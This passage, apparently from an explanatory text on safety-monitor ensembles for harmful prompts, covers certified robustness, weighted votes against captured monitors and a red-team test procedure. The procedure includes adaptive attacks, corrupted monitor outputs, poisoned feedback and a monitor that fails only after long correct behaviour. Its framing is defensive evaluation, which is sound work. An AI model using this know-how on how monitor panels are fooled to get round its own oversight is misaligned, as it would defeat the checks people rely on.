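*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measures the share of directions in which a change lowers every member's confidence at once. Ideally, this share is zero, but for two members that requires gradients pointing in exactly opposite directions, which is unlikely if both have learned to recognize the same danger.

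The weights that give the best certificate aren't necessarily equal. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) presents a method for choosing weights that maximize a proven lower limit on the margin, and reports that equal weights can't guarantee an improvement when there are few candidate models. A developer who caps weights to protect against a captured monitor may therefore weaken the guarantee against altered inputs.

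Another technique, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by enough, no small change to the input can overturn it. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) proves a guarantee for ensembles of such classifiers and derives the weight of each classifier from theory instead of fitting the weights to training data. Combining models trained with different methods can reduce the variation in the ensemble's output, which extends the guarantee to larger changes.

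Some theorems about ensembles give weaker guarantees than a certificate does. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if members fail independently, the failure rate of a majority vote under attack falls exponentially with the number of members, and it gives similar limits for weakly correlated members. If an attack fools each member 30% of the time and they fail independently, a vote of three fails 21.6% of the time and a vote of eleven fails 7.8% of the time. However, a developer doesn't know whether members will fail independently under attack.

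### Why text is harder to certify

A certificate needs a precise description of the changes an attacker may make. For images, this can be a limit on the size of the perturbation. But text has no such natural limit, and nobody has formally defined the set of texts that would still get the same harmful answer.

A developer could certify a narrower set of changes, such as replacing words with listed synonyms. A prompt of 50 words with 20 options for each still has about 10⁶⁵ versions, so the proof would have to cover them without checking each one. The proof also would not apply to a request that the attacker rewrote from scratch.

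Certifying a panel against captured monitors is much easier, because the attacker changes a few numbers instead of the text. In a weighted vote, a blocked prompt stays blocked despite any K captured monitors if the total weight of the alarms exceeds the threshold by more than the sum of the K largest weights. When all five monitors in the earlier panel raise an alarm, the decision is safe against any one captured monitor, but not if the attacker captures A and one other. Capping the weights at 1.39 makes the decision safe against any two. This guarantee assumes the other monitors' outputs stay the same, so it doesn't cover a prompt that also misleads one of them.

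### How to test a learned aggregator

Since no certificate covers free text, developers have to rely on tests. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers*, point out that classical design methods don't take attackers into account, so a system may have vulnerabilities that ordinary testing misses. The evidence on combined detectors suggests the following procedure:

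1. State what the attacker knows and controls, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Include an attacker who knows the weights.
2. Measure detection and false alarms on new, ordinary traffic, at the threshold the system will use.
3. Attack the assembled panel with methods designed for its combining rule. Also try inputs that fooled single monitors or a plain average of their scores. Count a dangerous prompt as missed if any of these attacks gets it through.
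4. Remove each monitor in turn, then corrupt its output by silencing it, making it raise constant alarms, withholding its score or shifting the score slightly. Repeat this for pairs.
5. If the panel keeps learning, corrupt some of its feedback, and include a monitor that answers correctly for a long time before it fails.
6. Report the worst result beside ordinary detection and false alarms, with the same figures for the best single monitor and an unweighted vote.

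The fourth step takes little work because the developer can reuse recorded scores instead of running the monitors again, and five monitors give only five single cases and ten pairs. The third step takes far more work and gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, so the report should also include how much effort went into it.

An average over the corrupted cases would hide the main weakness of an unevenly weighted panel, the damage from losing its most heavily weighted monitor. Averages can still be useful for tuning. Demontis and colleagues chose the caps with the highest sum of ordinary detection and a small multiple of average detection under attack, so that the caps wouldn't reduce ordinary accuracy too much. A developer who tunes an aggregator this way needs attacks not used in tuning for the final test, and has to repeat that test whenever the weights, the threshold or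 one of the monitors changes.
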